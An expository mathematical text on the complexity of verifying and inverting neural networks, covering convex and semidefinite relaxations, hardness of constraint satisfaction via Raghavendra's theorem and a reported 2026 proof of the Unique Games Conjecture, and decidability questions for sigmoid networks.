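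All these lower bounds also depend on how we encode the problem. Barak points out that if any polynomial-time encoding were allowed, the hierarchy could simulate every polynomial-time algorithm. For the parity network, we could run Gaussian elimination first and clip the output at $3m-1$ if the system has no solution. The network would still compute the same function, but even interval bounds would now exclude the target.

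### When the relaxation is hard to solve

A relaxation can be harder than the problem it replaces. For example, a single unit $y=\sigma(x)$ with $0\le x\le1$ has a largest output of 1. Let $\delta$ be 1 if a given 3-SAT formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. The set of points with $0\le x\le1$ and $x\le y\le x+\delta$ is convex and contains every input-output pair of the unit. The largest $y$ in this set is $1+\delta$, so computing the relaxation's bound is NP-hard. This relaxation is contrived, but semidefinite programming raises a similar issue in practice, because exact semidefinite feasibility is not known to be in NP.

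A hard relaxation shows that the network problem is hard only if a fast algorithm for the network problem would also solve the relaxation. One way to guarantee this is to prove that both problems always have the same optimum. Two convex problems have the same optimum as the network problem for every ReLU network.

One of them uses the convex hull of the network's graph, which is the smallest convex set containing all the points $(x,N(x))$ for permitted inputs $x$. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points on the graph. The value of a linear function there is the same average of its values on the graph, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Therefore

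$$\max_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{hull}} c\cdot y\;=\;\max_{x\in X}\,c\cdot N(x).$$

The right-hand side is NP-hard to compute, so the left-hand side is too, even though it is only the maximum of a linear function over a convex set.

A relaxation can have exponentially many inequalities and still be solvable in polynomial time, as the single-unit relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues shows. The ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems, needs only a fast way to find an inequality that a given point violates. Optimizing over the convex hull of a whole network is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find a violated inequality for every point outside that hull unless P = NP.

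The equivalence holds for maximisation but not directly for inversion. Consider the network with outputs $(x,|x|)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the target $(0,1)$. The target is the midpoint of the outputs $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so it lies in the hull, but no input produces it. To use the hull for inversion, we first add units that compute the distance from the target, here $|x|+(1-|x|)$. This distance is 1 for every input, so it is also 1 throughout the hull of the extended network. A preimage would require a distance of 0, so the target has none.

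### An exact convex program

The other equivalent problem is the completely positive program of Brown and colleagues. It starts from the same products as the semidefinite relaxation. Split each weighted sum into $t=h-g$, where $h=\sigma(t)$ and $g=\sigma(-t)$, and split each input in the same way. Let the vector $v$ contain all these nonnegative numbers, together with slack variables that turn the limits on the inputs into equations. A matrix $V$ stands for the products of the entries of $v$. Every linear equation $w\cdot v=b$ in the network gives two constraints, and every unit gives one more:

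$$w\cdot v=b,\qquad w^\top Vw=b^2,\qquad V_{hg}=0.$$

The last constraint says that the entry for the product of $h$ and $g$ is zero. All these constraints are linear in $v$ and $V$. The only other requirement is that the full matrix be completely positive, which means that for some vectors without negative entries,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&v^\top\\ v&V\end{pmatrix}=\sum_k\begin{pmatrix}\xi_k\\ v_k\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\xi_k\\ v_k\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}.$$

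To see why this is exact, expand a sum of squares:

$$\sum_k(w\cdot v_k-b\,\xi_k)^2=w^\top Vw-2b\,(w\cdot v)+b^2=b^2-2b^2+b^2=0.$$

Every square must be zero, so each $v_k/\xi_k$ satisfies the network's linear equations. The entry $V_{hg}$ is zero and is the sum of the nonnegative products $h_kg_k$, so each product is zero. Each $v_k/\xi_k$ therefore describes an actual run of the network. (Terms with $\xi_k=0$ vanish because the inputs are bounded.) The vector $v$ is the average of these runs with weights $\xi_k^2$, which add up to 1, so the program's optimum equals the network's.

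If the matrix is only positive semidefinite, the vectors $v_k$ may have negative entries. The squares are still zero, but the products $h_kg_k$ can have opposite signs and cancel in the sum. The doubly nonnegative relaxation allows this too, because it restricts only the entries of the full matrix. In the eight-clause example, its solution has the value 3 while the true maximum is 2, so the solution matrix cannot be completely positive.

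The completely positive program is convex, but it is NP-hard because it is exact. All the difficulty lies in requiring the matrix to be completely positive, a condition that *On the Computational Complexity of Membership Problems for the Completely Positive Cone* (2011) proves is NP-hard even to check. Convexity makes every local optimum global, but finding one efficiently also requires a fast way to tell whether a point is in the feasible set. Zhang and colleagues compare the program with mixed-integer linear programming, which is also exact but where the difficulty lies in searching over which units are on. The advantage of the completely positive program is that we can replace its one hard condition with a series of tractable approximations.

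### When a tractable relaxation is exact

If a relaxation can be solved in polynomial time and is exact for every network in a class, solving it gives the true maximum, so maximisation is tractable on that class. An approximate solver is enough if it can reach high accuracy quickly. The maximum is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have limited length, so a close enough approximation determines it exactly.

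This requires a proof of exactness for the whole class. If a relaxation happens to be exact on one network, the user may not know it. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, note that when a semidefinite bound fails to certify safety, we cannot tell whether the network is unsafe or the relaxation is loose. If the relaxation is proven exact, the same failure shows that an unsafe input exists. For inversion, the proof must cover the network together with the added units that measure the distance from the target.

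A relaxation can give the exact maximum without giving an input that attains it. For the network $|x|=\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the triangle relaxation returns the correct maximum of 1. But one of its optimal solutions has $x=0$, where the network outputs 0. This solution is the average of the two true optima, $-1$ and $1$. The completely positive program has the same problem, since Brown and colleagues prove only that its solution is an average of optimal runs.

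If the network has only one optimal run, the average must be that run. Otherwise, we can try to make the optimum unique by changing the objective slightly. In the example, maximising $|x|+0.01x$ gives $x=1$. A slower method finds the activation pattern one unit at a time, by requiring each unit to be on and checking whether the bound drops. A yes-or-no procedure for reachability can also find the pattern one unit at a time. Changing the objective and testing units with the bound both work only if the relaxation is also exact for the changed problems.

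A rank-one semidefinite solution gives an input directly, but the solver may return a different optimal solution. For $|x|$, the vector for $x$ in the geometric picture can be perpendicular to $\vec e$. The maximum is then correct, but the input read from the solution is again 0.

### When the network problem is hard

If maximisation is NP-hard on a class of networks and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time relaxation is exact on the whole class. Every such relaxation has a gap on infinitely many of the networks. If it had a gap on only finitely many, an algorithm could store the answers for those and use the relaxation for the rest, which would solve the problem in polynomial time.

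Different relaxations may fail on different networks. No single network makes them all fail, because we can always clip its output at the true maximum, which makes interval bounds exact. We cannot infer from NP-hardness how common these failures are. If P ≠ NP, the doubly nonnegative relaxation must fail on infinitely many networks, but it was exact on nearly all the small random networks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

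Hardness of approximation tells us how large the gap must be. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish parity networks whose maximum is at least $(3-\varepsilon)m$ from those whose maximum is at most $(2.5+\varepsilon)m$. A relaxation never returns less than the true maximum, so its bound is at least $(3-\varepsilon)m$ for every network of the first kind. If its bound were always lower for the second kind, it would distinguish the two. So for some network of the second kind its bound is at least $(3-\varepsilon)m$, which makes the gap at least

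$$(3-\varepsilon)m-(2.5+\varepsilon)m=\left(\tfrac12-2\varepsilon\right)m.$$

The triangle relaxation always returns $3m$. Some assignment satisfies at least half the equations, so the relaxation's gap is at most $m/2$. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time relaxation has a worst-case gap on parity networks more than a tiny fraction of $m$ below $m/2$. The sum-of-squares lower bound gives almost the same gap without assuming P ≠ NP, but it applies only to the sum-of-squares hierarchy.

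A similar argument applies to sets of outputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that for networks of width 6, it is NP-hard to tell whether some output comes within $\delta$ of a target region or every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. Suppose a relaxation replaces the set of outputs with a larger set, and we can check in polynomial time whether the larger set comes within $\delta$ of the region. If P ≠ NP, then for some network whose outputs all stay more than $2\delta$ away, the larger set still comes within $\delta$, so it contains a point more than $\delta$ from every true output. Since $\delta$ is part of the input, this guaranteed error may be very small.

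| Inference | Valid? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The relaxation is loose, so the network problem is hard. | No | Parity networks are a counterexample: Gaussian elimination inverts them at target $3m$, but sum-of-squares relaxations need degree proportional to $n$ to exclude that target. |
| The relaxation is hard to solve, so the network problem is hard. | Only with a link | A fast algorithm for the network problem must also solve the relaxation. This holds for the convex hull and the completely positive program, which have the same optimum as the network. |
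| A polynomial-time relaxation is exact on a class of networks, so maximisation is tractable there. | Yes | The proof of exactness must cover the whole class. Finding an input also requires a unique optimum, a rank-one solution or exactness on the changed problems. |
| The network problem is NP-hard, so every polynomial-time relaxation has a gap on some networks. | Yes, if P ≠ NP | The networks may differ from one relaxation to another. Hardness of approximation gives the gap a minimum size. |

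## For which problems does failure of a semidefinite relaxation prove hardness?

A loose relaxation does not generally prove that a problem is hard, as the parity networks showed, but it does for constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs). If the bound from a CSP's standard semidefinite relaxation is wrong by some factor on even one instance, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the CSP noticeably better than that factor across all instances unless P = NP. Until October 2026, this result depended on the unproven Unique Games Conjecture.

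### Max-Cut and its relaxation

A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) has variables with finitely many values and constraints from a fixed list of types, each on a few variables. The aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Examples include 3-SAT, parity equations and the simpler Max-Cut, where the aim is to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In Max-Cut, each vertex $i$ gets a value $x_i=\pm1$, and each edge is a constraint that its two ends differ. The edge $ij$ contributes $(1-x_ix_j)/2$ to the total, which is 1 if its ends differ and 0 otherwise.

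The semidefinite relaxation replaces each number by a vector of length 1:

$$\max\sum_{\text{edges } ij}\frac{1-\vec v_i\cdot\vec v_j}{2},\qquad |\vec v_i|=1.$$

In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups. The relaxation allows three vectors at angles of 120°, with dot products of $-\tfrac12$. Each edge then contributes $\tfrac34$, which gives a bound of 2.25. The true maximum of 2 is $2/2.25\approx0.889$ of that bound.

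Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, turn the vectors back into a cut by choosing a random hyperplane through the origin and grouping the vertices by the side on which their vectors lie. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ end up on different sides with probability $\theta/\pi$, while their edge contributes $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to the relaxation. The probability is always at least 0.878 times the contribution, and the ratio is smallest at about 134°. The average cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the relaxation's bound, and so at least 0.878 times the true maximum.

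Feige and Schechtman found graphs on which the true maximum is arbitrarily close to 0.878 of the relaxation's bound, so no analysis of this relaxation can guarantee a better ratio. A different algorithm might still have done better. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the NP-hardness proof that does not need the Unique Games Conjecture ruled out only ratios above $\tfrac{16}{17}\approx0.941$.

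### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a CSP on a graph in which each vertex gets one of $R$ labels. As *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines it, each edge carries a one-to-one matching between the labels of its two ends, so the label at one end determines the only acceptable label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every edge, it is easy to find by trying each of the $R$ labels at one vertex in each connected component and following the edges to label the rest.

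Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard when a few edges may fail. His conjecture is that for all positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labelling satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the edges from games where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction $\delta$. If he is right, then with enough labels no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish games where 99% of the edges can be satisfied from games where at most 1% can, unless P = NP.

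### How a gap becomes a hardness proof

Raghavendra (2008), in *Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?*, proved that if the conjecture is true, a gap in the standard "basic" relaxation of any CSP gives a matching hardness result. This relaxation has a vector for each variable and, for each constraint, a probability distribution over the values of its variables. The dot products of the vectors must match the probabilities that pairs of variables agree. For Max-Cut, this is the relaxation above.

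In the triangle, each edge's distribution makes its two ends differ with probability $\tfrac34$. No distribution over all three vertices does this for every edge, because at most two of the three pairs can differ at once. The proof uses this inconsistency in two steps.

Let $f$ be a function that takes $R$ bits, written as $\pm1$, and returns one bit. The test draws $R$ independent pairs of bits from the distribution of a triangle edge. The pairs form two strings that differ in about three quarters of their positions, and $f$ passes if it returns different bits for the two strings. A "dictator", which returns one of its input bits, passes with probability $\tfrac34$. The majority function on a long string passes with probability close to $\tfrac23$. This is because the sum of many random bits is approximately Gaussian, so taking the majority works like checking which side of a random hyperplane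 each of two vectors 120° apart lies on.

No function does noticeably better than the majority unless some input bit has a large influence on it. To prove this, one extends $f$ to real numbers and replaces the bits with Gaussian numbers that have the same correlations. This hardly changes the pass probability if no bit has much influence and the test adds a little noise to its strings. Projecting the triangle's three vectors onto random directions gives three strings of Gaussian numbers in which every pair has the required correlation. Three strings of bits could not have these correlations, because they cannot all differ from one another in three quarters of their positions. Applying $f$ to the three Gaussian strings gives a cut of the triangle, which contains at most two of the three edges, so the pass probability is at most slightly above $\tfrac23$.

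The second step builds a graph from a unique game with $R$ labels by replacing each vertex of the game with $2^R$ new ones, one for each string of $R$ bits. Since $R$ is fixed, this enlarges the game only by a constant factor. A cut of the graph assigns $\pm1$ to every new vertex, so it defines a function on $R$-bit strings for each vertex of the game. The edges join pairs of strings that the test might compare, and each edge is weighted by the probability of that comparison. The test compares functions that belong to neighbours of the same game vertex, after reordering the bit positions so that matching labels line up.

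If some labelling satisfies nearly every edge of the game, choosing each vertex's function to be the dictator for its label gives a cut that contains nearly $\tfrac34$ of the total weight. If a cut contains noticeably more than $\tfrac23$ of the weight, many of the functions have influential positions. Each function has only a few such positions, so labelling its vertex with one of them at random satisfies more than a fraction $\delta$ of the game's edges. An algorithm that could tell whether the largest cut contains about $\tfrac34$ or about $\tfrac23$ of the weight would therefore solve the unique games problem.

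The same argument works for any CSP instance. If the relaxation's bound is a fraction $c$ of the constraints and the true maximum is a fraction $s$, then for every $\eta>0$ it is hard to distinguish instances with maximum at least $c-\eta$ from those with maximum at most $s+\eta$. A cycle of five vertices has $c\approx0.905$ and $s=0.8$, which rules out approximation ratios above 0.885. The graphs of Feige and Schechtman lower this threshold to 0.878, the ratio that the algorithm achieves.

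*How to round any CSP* (Raghavendra and Steurer, 2009) gives a rounding method that achieves the basic relaxation's worst-case ratio for every CSP. It also reports that adding large classes of valid inequalities does not improve this ratio.

Parity equations are not a counterexample because of the small loss $\eta$. Their relaxation can have $c=1$ while $s$ is close to $\tfrac12$, but the theorem implies hardness only for systems that are *almost* solvable, and Gaussian elimination solves the exactly solvable ones. The theorem is also about the worst case, so a gap on the triangle does not make the triangle hard to cut. *On the optimality of semidefinite relaxations for average-case and generalized constraint satisfaction* (Barak, Kindler and Steurer, 2013) proposes that the basic relaxation is also optimal for random instances, a hypothesis supported by indirect evidence.

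### The conjecture is now a theorem

OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and the company published the proof on 6 October 2026 among 722 mathematical manuscripts. The proof is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the accompanying Lean formalisation has 475 files and covers the full statement. The conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a prompt about the threshold set by the basic semidefinite relaxation.

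The reduction needs a way to encode labels so that a little noise rarely changes a correct encoding but exposes an incorrect one. Xie explains that earlier researchers proposed more complicated tests for this purpose but could not fit them into a full reduction. The new proof keeps an existing test and changes the noise using a recursive construction.

The release also has proofs that do not use unique games. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a direct proof that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard, even on unweighted graphs. In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that there are also direct proofs for all CSPs. She found the main paper impossible to read without AI help and described its encoding as "alien craziness". Lance Fortnow has since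 obtained a clearer version from Claude, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026).

Raghavendra's theorem therefore now requires only P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, for every CSP, no polynomial-time algorithm beats the worst-case approximation ratio of the basic semidefinite relaxation by a fixed amount.

The theorem does not give the ratio, which researchers have to work out for each CSP. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents instances with clauses of lengths 1, 3, 4 and 5 on which the ratio is below 0.8742. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves $\tfrac78$ on such formulas, even though a random assignment satisfies each clause of three or more literals with probability at least $\tfrac78$. The theorem does not rule out algorithms that are slower than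 polynomial but faster than exponential, which already exist for unique games. Xie notes that the new reduction is compatible with them because it produces games enormously larger than the formulas.

### What carries over to networks

Verifying a network is not a CSP, because the inputs are real numbers, a single unit can depend on thousands of them with arbitrary weights, and deeper layers depend on the inputs only through other units. Raghavendra's proof requires variables with finitely many values and a fixed list of small constraints, so a gap in a network's semidefinite relaxation does not produce a test of the kind described above. Hardness carries over only if we encode a CSP as a network.

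Max-Cut has an especially simple encoding, a version of the cut network of Froese and colleagues. With inputs between $-1$ and $1$, let

$$N(x)=\frac12\sum_{\text{edges } ij}\big(\sigma(x_i-x_j)+\sigma(x_j-x_i)\big)=\frac12\sum_{\text{edges } ij}|x_i-x_j|.$$

This function is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the box, where every input is $\pm1$ and the output counts the edges in a cut. The network's maximum is therefore the size of the largest cut. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this maximum within a ratio above 0.878, and every polynomial-time relaxation overestimates it by at least 13.8% in the worst case on these networks. The Goemans–Williamson relaxation of the graph achieves this limit.

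The standard relaxations of the network are looser than the Goemans–Williamson relaxation. In the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, an edge can contribute up to $\tfrac12|\vec v_i-\vec v_j|$. In the Goemans–Williamson relaxation, it contributes the square of that number, which is no larger because the number is at most 1.

| Graph | Largest cut | Goemans–Williamson | Network's semidefinite relaxation | Network's triangle relaxation |
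|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 2.25 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Cycle of 5 vertices | 4 | 4.52 | 4.76 | 5 |
| All pairs of 100 vertices joined | 2,500 | 2,500 | 3,518 | 4,950 |

In the last row, the network's semidefinite bound is 41% too high, although the best cut obviously splits the vertices into two groups of 50. If we treated this gap as a hardness result, we would wrongly conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio much above 0.71 for Max-Cut. Raghavendra's theorem is about the basic relaxation of the CSP, and we cannot substitute the relaxation of a network that encodes the CSP.

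### When the encoding shrinks the gap

Other encodings preserve less of the hardness. Håstad's theorem for 3-SAT concerns formulas in which either all $m$ clauses can be true at once or at most slightly over $\tfrac78$ of them can. The maximum of Soltanalian's network is proportional to the largest number of clauses that can be true at once, so it differs between the two cases by the same ratio.

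Suppose the network instead uses the M-shaped gadgets, with each variable's gadget weighted by the number of clauses that contain the variable, as in the parity network. The maximum is then $3m$ minus the smallest possible number of false clauses, which is $3m$ in one case and about $2.875m$ in the other, a ratio of 0.958. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time relaxation therefore overestimates the maximum by at least about 4.3% on some of these networks, compared with about 14% on some of Soltanalian's.

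The loss can be even greater with unweighted gadgets, as in the original 3-SAT construction. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 10,000 clauses, and every assignment violates at least 1,000 clauses. Every input of $\pm1$s then scores at most $100-1{,}000=-900$, but the origin scores 0. A satisfiable formula would score 100, so a difference of 1,000 clauses becomes a difference of at most 100 in the output.

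The ratio also depends on the output bias. Subtracting $2.875m$ from the weighted network's output leaves the additive gap at $m/8$ but moves the lower maximum close to zero, so the ratio between the two cases becomes as large as we like. An exact threshold such as 0.878 therefore carries over only when the output is proportional to the number of satisfied constraints.

### How large must a semidefinite program be?

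A larger semidefinite program might avoid these gaps, but *Lower bounds on the size of semidefinite programming relaxations* (Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer, 2015) proves limits on this approach that hold even if P = NP. One limit concerns the cut polytope, the smallest convex set that contains every cut of $n$ vertices, where each cut is written as a list of which pairs of vertices it separates. Any semidefinite program that describes this polytope exactly has size at least $2^{n^c}$, for some constant $c>0$.

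This applies to a hidden layer with the units $\sigma(x_i-x_j)$ for all ordered pairs of $n$ inputs. Adding the two units for a pair gives $|x_i-x_j|$. When the inputs are between 0 and 1, the rising-threshold argument shows that the list of these values is an average of cuts. An exact semidefinite description of the layer's convex hull would therefore also describe the cut polytope. The whole-layer relaxation closed the gap for the eight-clause network, but for this layer of only $n(n-1)$ units it requires a semidefinite program of size at least $2^{n^c}$.

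Lee and colleagues prove that, for approximating CSPs, polynomial-size semidefinite programs are no more powerful than sum-of-squares relaxations of constant degree, so none of them achieves a ratio better than $\tfrac78$ for 3-SAT. In their setting, the feasible set may depend on the number of variables but not on the formula, which enters only through the objective. This rules out solving the instance first and building the answer into the relaxation.

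Even an exponential lower bound of this kind does not prove that a problem is hard. A perfect matching pairs up all the vertices of a graph along its edges, and a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one has been known since the 1960s. Yet *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a result that perfect matching has exponential semidefinite complexity.

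## What changes when the activation is smooth or is approximated?

ReLU inversion is in NP because activation patterns serve as certificates, and Sälzer and Lange's argument covers every activation made of finitely many linear pieces. The sigmoid function $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, tanh and the square function have no linear pieces, so they have no such certificate. The input itself may not work as a certificate either, because it may be irrational. For example, a unit that squares its input outputs 2 only when the input is $\pm\sqrt2$.

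A curved set of permitted inputs is less of a problem than a curved activation. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that checking robustness is in coNP for piecewise-linear activations if distance is the largest or the total change to the coordinates. His proof fails for Euclidean distance because a quadratic inequality defines the ball, and he suggests that the complexity then rises from NP towards ∃ℝ. But checking only whether the label changes is still in coNP. For a fixed activation pattern, the inputs with a different label form a region with flat sides, and finding its nearest point is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

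### Polynomial activations

Units that can square can also multiply, because

$$ab=\tfrac12\big((a+b)^2-a^2-b^2\big).$$

A network of such units can therefore compute any polynomial, and deciding whether it reaches a target means deciding whether some polynomial equations have a real solution. *Complexity of Reachability Problems* (Wurm, 2023) proves that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation. The problem is still decidable, because Tarski found an algorithm for all such questions about real polynomials.

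Even running these networks exactly can take a lot of time and memory. For example, forty layers that each square their input turn 2 into a number with more than a trillion binary digits.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) measures how hard a particular network is to verify by the shape of its decision boundary, the set of inputs where two labels tie. Robustness is the distance from an image to this boundary. If the boundary is smooth, the line from the image to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, so an algorithm can find every point with this property and take the closest. A third label may score higher at that point, but then the straight path from the image has already crossed the boundary with that label, so the algorithm can treat each rival label separately.

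The number of such points, including those with complex coordinates, is called the Euclidean distance degree. For two inputs and one hidden layer of squares, the boundary may be an ellipse, which has four of these points for a typical image, or a circle, which has two. With $n$ inputs, a typical boundary of degree 2 has $2n$ and a typical boundary of degree 3 has $3(2^n-1)$, so for ten inputs the numbers are 20 and 3,069. "Lightning" self-attention is a simplified version of the attention layers in language models, and its outputs are cubic polynomials. Alexandr and colleagues found that its boundary has fewer of these points than a typical cubic. Their exact algorithm follows all the complex solutions of a system of equations, and the general upper bound on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

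### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are interchangeable here, because $\tanh z=2s(2z)-1$ and the surrounding weights can absorb the constants. With one hidden layer, they lead back to polynomials. If we write $z_i=e^{x_i}$, then for example

$$s(2x_1-x_2)=\frac{z_1^2}{z_1^2+z_2},$$

and conditions on the output become polynomial conditions on the $z_i$. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, credit earlier work by Ivanov and colleagues with the proof that verification is decidable in this case. A second hidden layer produces exponentials of these fractions, and the substitution no longer removes them.

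For deeper networks, Isac and colleagues prove that verification is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function is decidable. Their networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, $\ln(1+\max(0,z))$. One direction of the proof is simple. The sigmoid equation $y=s(t)$ is equivalent to $(e^t+1)\,y=e^t$, so an algorithm for the exponential theory can also decide any verification question about the network.

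For the other direction, the network has to express multiplication and exponentials using only fixed weights and linear conditions. Inversion provides the missing functions. If the network has an unknown input $a$ and its output $s(a)$ must equal $x$, then $a$ is the inverse sigmoid of $x$. For $0<x<1$, Isac and colleagues combine three such values:

$$s^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln(1+x)=\ln x.$$

At $x=\tfrac12$, the terms are $0$, $-1.099$ and $0.405$, which add up to $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.693$. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since $\ln(ab)=\ln a+\ln b$ for positive $a$ and $b$.

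Isac and colleagues need NLReLU for the last term and leave a proof without it to future work. Sigmoid alone is enough if the inputs can be any real numbers. Take inputs $v$ and $w$ and require $s(w)=\tfrac23$, which forces $w=\ln2$. If $y=s(v)$ and $x=s(v+w)$, then $x/(1-x)$ is twice $y/(1-y)$, which simplifies to

$$\frac1{1+y}=1-\frac x2.$$

This gives reciprocals of numbers between 1 and 2. Reciprocals give squares, because $\frac1t-\frac1{t+1}=\frac1{t^2+t}$, and squares give products. This works for numbers in a bounded range, but we can write any real unknown as a fraction of two bounded ones. The exponential comes from $e^a=s(a)/(1-s(a))$. Isac and colleagues' proof needs the exponential only for exponents between 0 and 1, because it uses a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie that reduces the full theory to the function $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$.

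The same construction shows that sigmoid reachability is at least as hard as ∃ℝ. Wurm's 2023 paper proves ∃ℝ-hardness for the exponential function and various sigmoidal activations.

Finding an image's label requires comparing the network's outputs exactly, which is difficult even for a single image. If two outputs differ, computing enough digits eventually shows which is larger, but if they are equal, computing more digits never proves it. Wurm points out that this affects robustness, where one can ask whether all nearby images share a label or whether they all have a particular label that the user names. For ReLU networks, each question reduces to the other in polynomial time. The obvious way to reduce the second question to the first requires computing the central image's label, which may be impossible with sigmoid units.

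Training has a similar difficulty. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that deciding whether suitable weights exist for a sigmoid network is equivalent to deciding the existential theory of the reals with the exponential function. With sine activations, the training problem is undecidable. Sine has infinitely many evenly spaced zeros, so it can pick out whole numbers. This makes training undecidable because no algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

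### Is the exponential question still open?

Tarski asked in 1951 whether his algorithm for the real numbers could be extended to the exponential function. The best answer so far is that of Macintyre and Wilkie, who proved in 1996 that the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture states that if $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least $n$ of the numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n,e^{z_1},\dots,e^{z_n}$ are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes on them. For 1 and $e$, this means that no such polynomial relates $e$ and $e^e$. The conjecture therefore rules out unexpected equalities, which computing more digits cannot settle. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) discusses the conjecture in connection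 with another kind of neural network.

Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof of the conditional result. Their axioms describe an ordered field with a function that equals its own derivative and is 1 at zero, in which every nonempty bounded set definable by a formula has a least upper bound. If Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers, every statement in the theory's language can be proved or refuted from these axioms. An algorithm can then decide a statement by listing all proofs until it finds one of the statement or its negation. They recall that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so proving decidability unconditionally would also prove that weaker form, which is still open.

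Tarski's question still appears to be open. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* described decidability as a conjecture. In November, Iizuka and Konomi still had to assume a weak form of Schanuel's conjecture in *Algebraic independence of regulators of number fields*. So for deep sigmoid networks, there is no known verifier that always reaches a correct decision. A positive answer to Tarski's question would provide one, but that verifier might be far too slow to use.

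### Replacing one activation with another

A natural way around this problem is to replace each sigmoid with a simpler function, such as a piecewise linear one. Each replacement causes a small error that later layers can magnify.

Suppose every layer has weight norm at most $K$, meaning that the absolute values of the weights entering any unit add up to at most $K$. Suppose also that the original activation never changes faster than its input, as is true of ReLU and tanh, and that its replacement is always within $\delta$ of it. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in any unit after $k$ layers. The weighted sums entering the next layer are then wrong by at most $Ke_k$. The original activation does not increase this error, and replacing it adds at most $\delta$. Starting from $e_0=0$, we get

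$$e_{k+1}\le Ke_k+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_L\le(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{L-1})\,\delta.$$

For $K=4$ and five layers, the errors add up to at most

$$(1+4+16+64+256)\,\delta=341\,\delta.$$

Three quarters of this bound comes from the first layer, whose error passes through four more layers. A network with one ReLU per layer, weights of 4 and a positive input reaches the bound, since replacing $\max(0,z)$ by $\max(0,z)+\delta$ changes its result by exactly $341\delta$. Adding a linear output layer with the same norm raises the bound to $1{,}364\delta$.

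The sigmoid's slope is at most $\tfrac14$, which reduces each factor of 4 to 1, so the five layers contribute at most $5\delta$.

A safety proof for the approximate network applies to the real one only if the proof's margin is larger than the total error. Suppose the output must stay below 3 and $\delta=0.001$, which makes the total error at most 0.341. If a verifier proves that the approximate output never exceeds 2.4, the real output is safe. If it can prove only a limit of 2.7, the real output might still reach 3.041.

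Hardness proofs need a margin too. The "yes" cases can move down by the error while the "no" cases move up, so to be sure that a proof survives, the gap between them must be more than twice the error. The 3-SAT network with M-shaped gadgets has such a gap. If each clause uses three different variables, its maximum is $n$ for a satisfiable formula and at most $n-1$ for an unsatisfiable one. Replace each ReLU with the smooth function

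$$\frac{\ln(1+e^{\beta z})}{\beta},$$

called softplus, which is within $\delta=(\ln2)/\beta$ of ReLU everywhere. The output weights of each gadget add up to 6 in absolute value and each clause unit has weight 1, so the total error is at most $(6n+m)\delta$. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, $\beta=1{,}400$ keeps it below $\tfrac12$.

The smooth network then exceeds $n-\tfrac12$ somewhere if the formula is satisfiable and stays below it everywhere otherwise. Its output at the origin is less than $n-\tfrac12$ in both cases. Since the output is continuous, some input gives exactly $n-\tfrac12$ if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Exact inversion is therefore NP-hard for softplus networks as well. (The original target $n$ would not work, because the smooth network may fall just short of it.)

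### Enclosing the activation

A verifier can avoid this calculation by bounding each activation above and below, as the triangle relaxation does for ReLU. The method is sound however loose the bounds are, but loose bounds make proofs harder to find.

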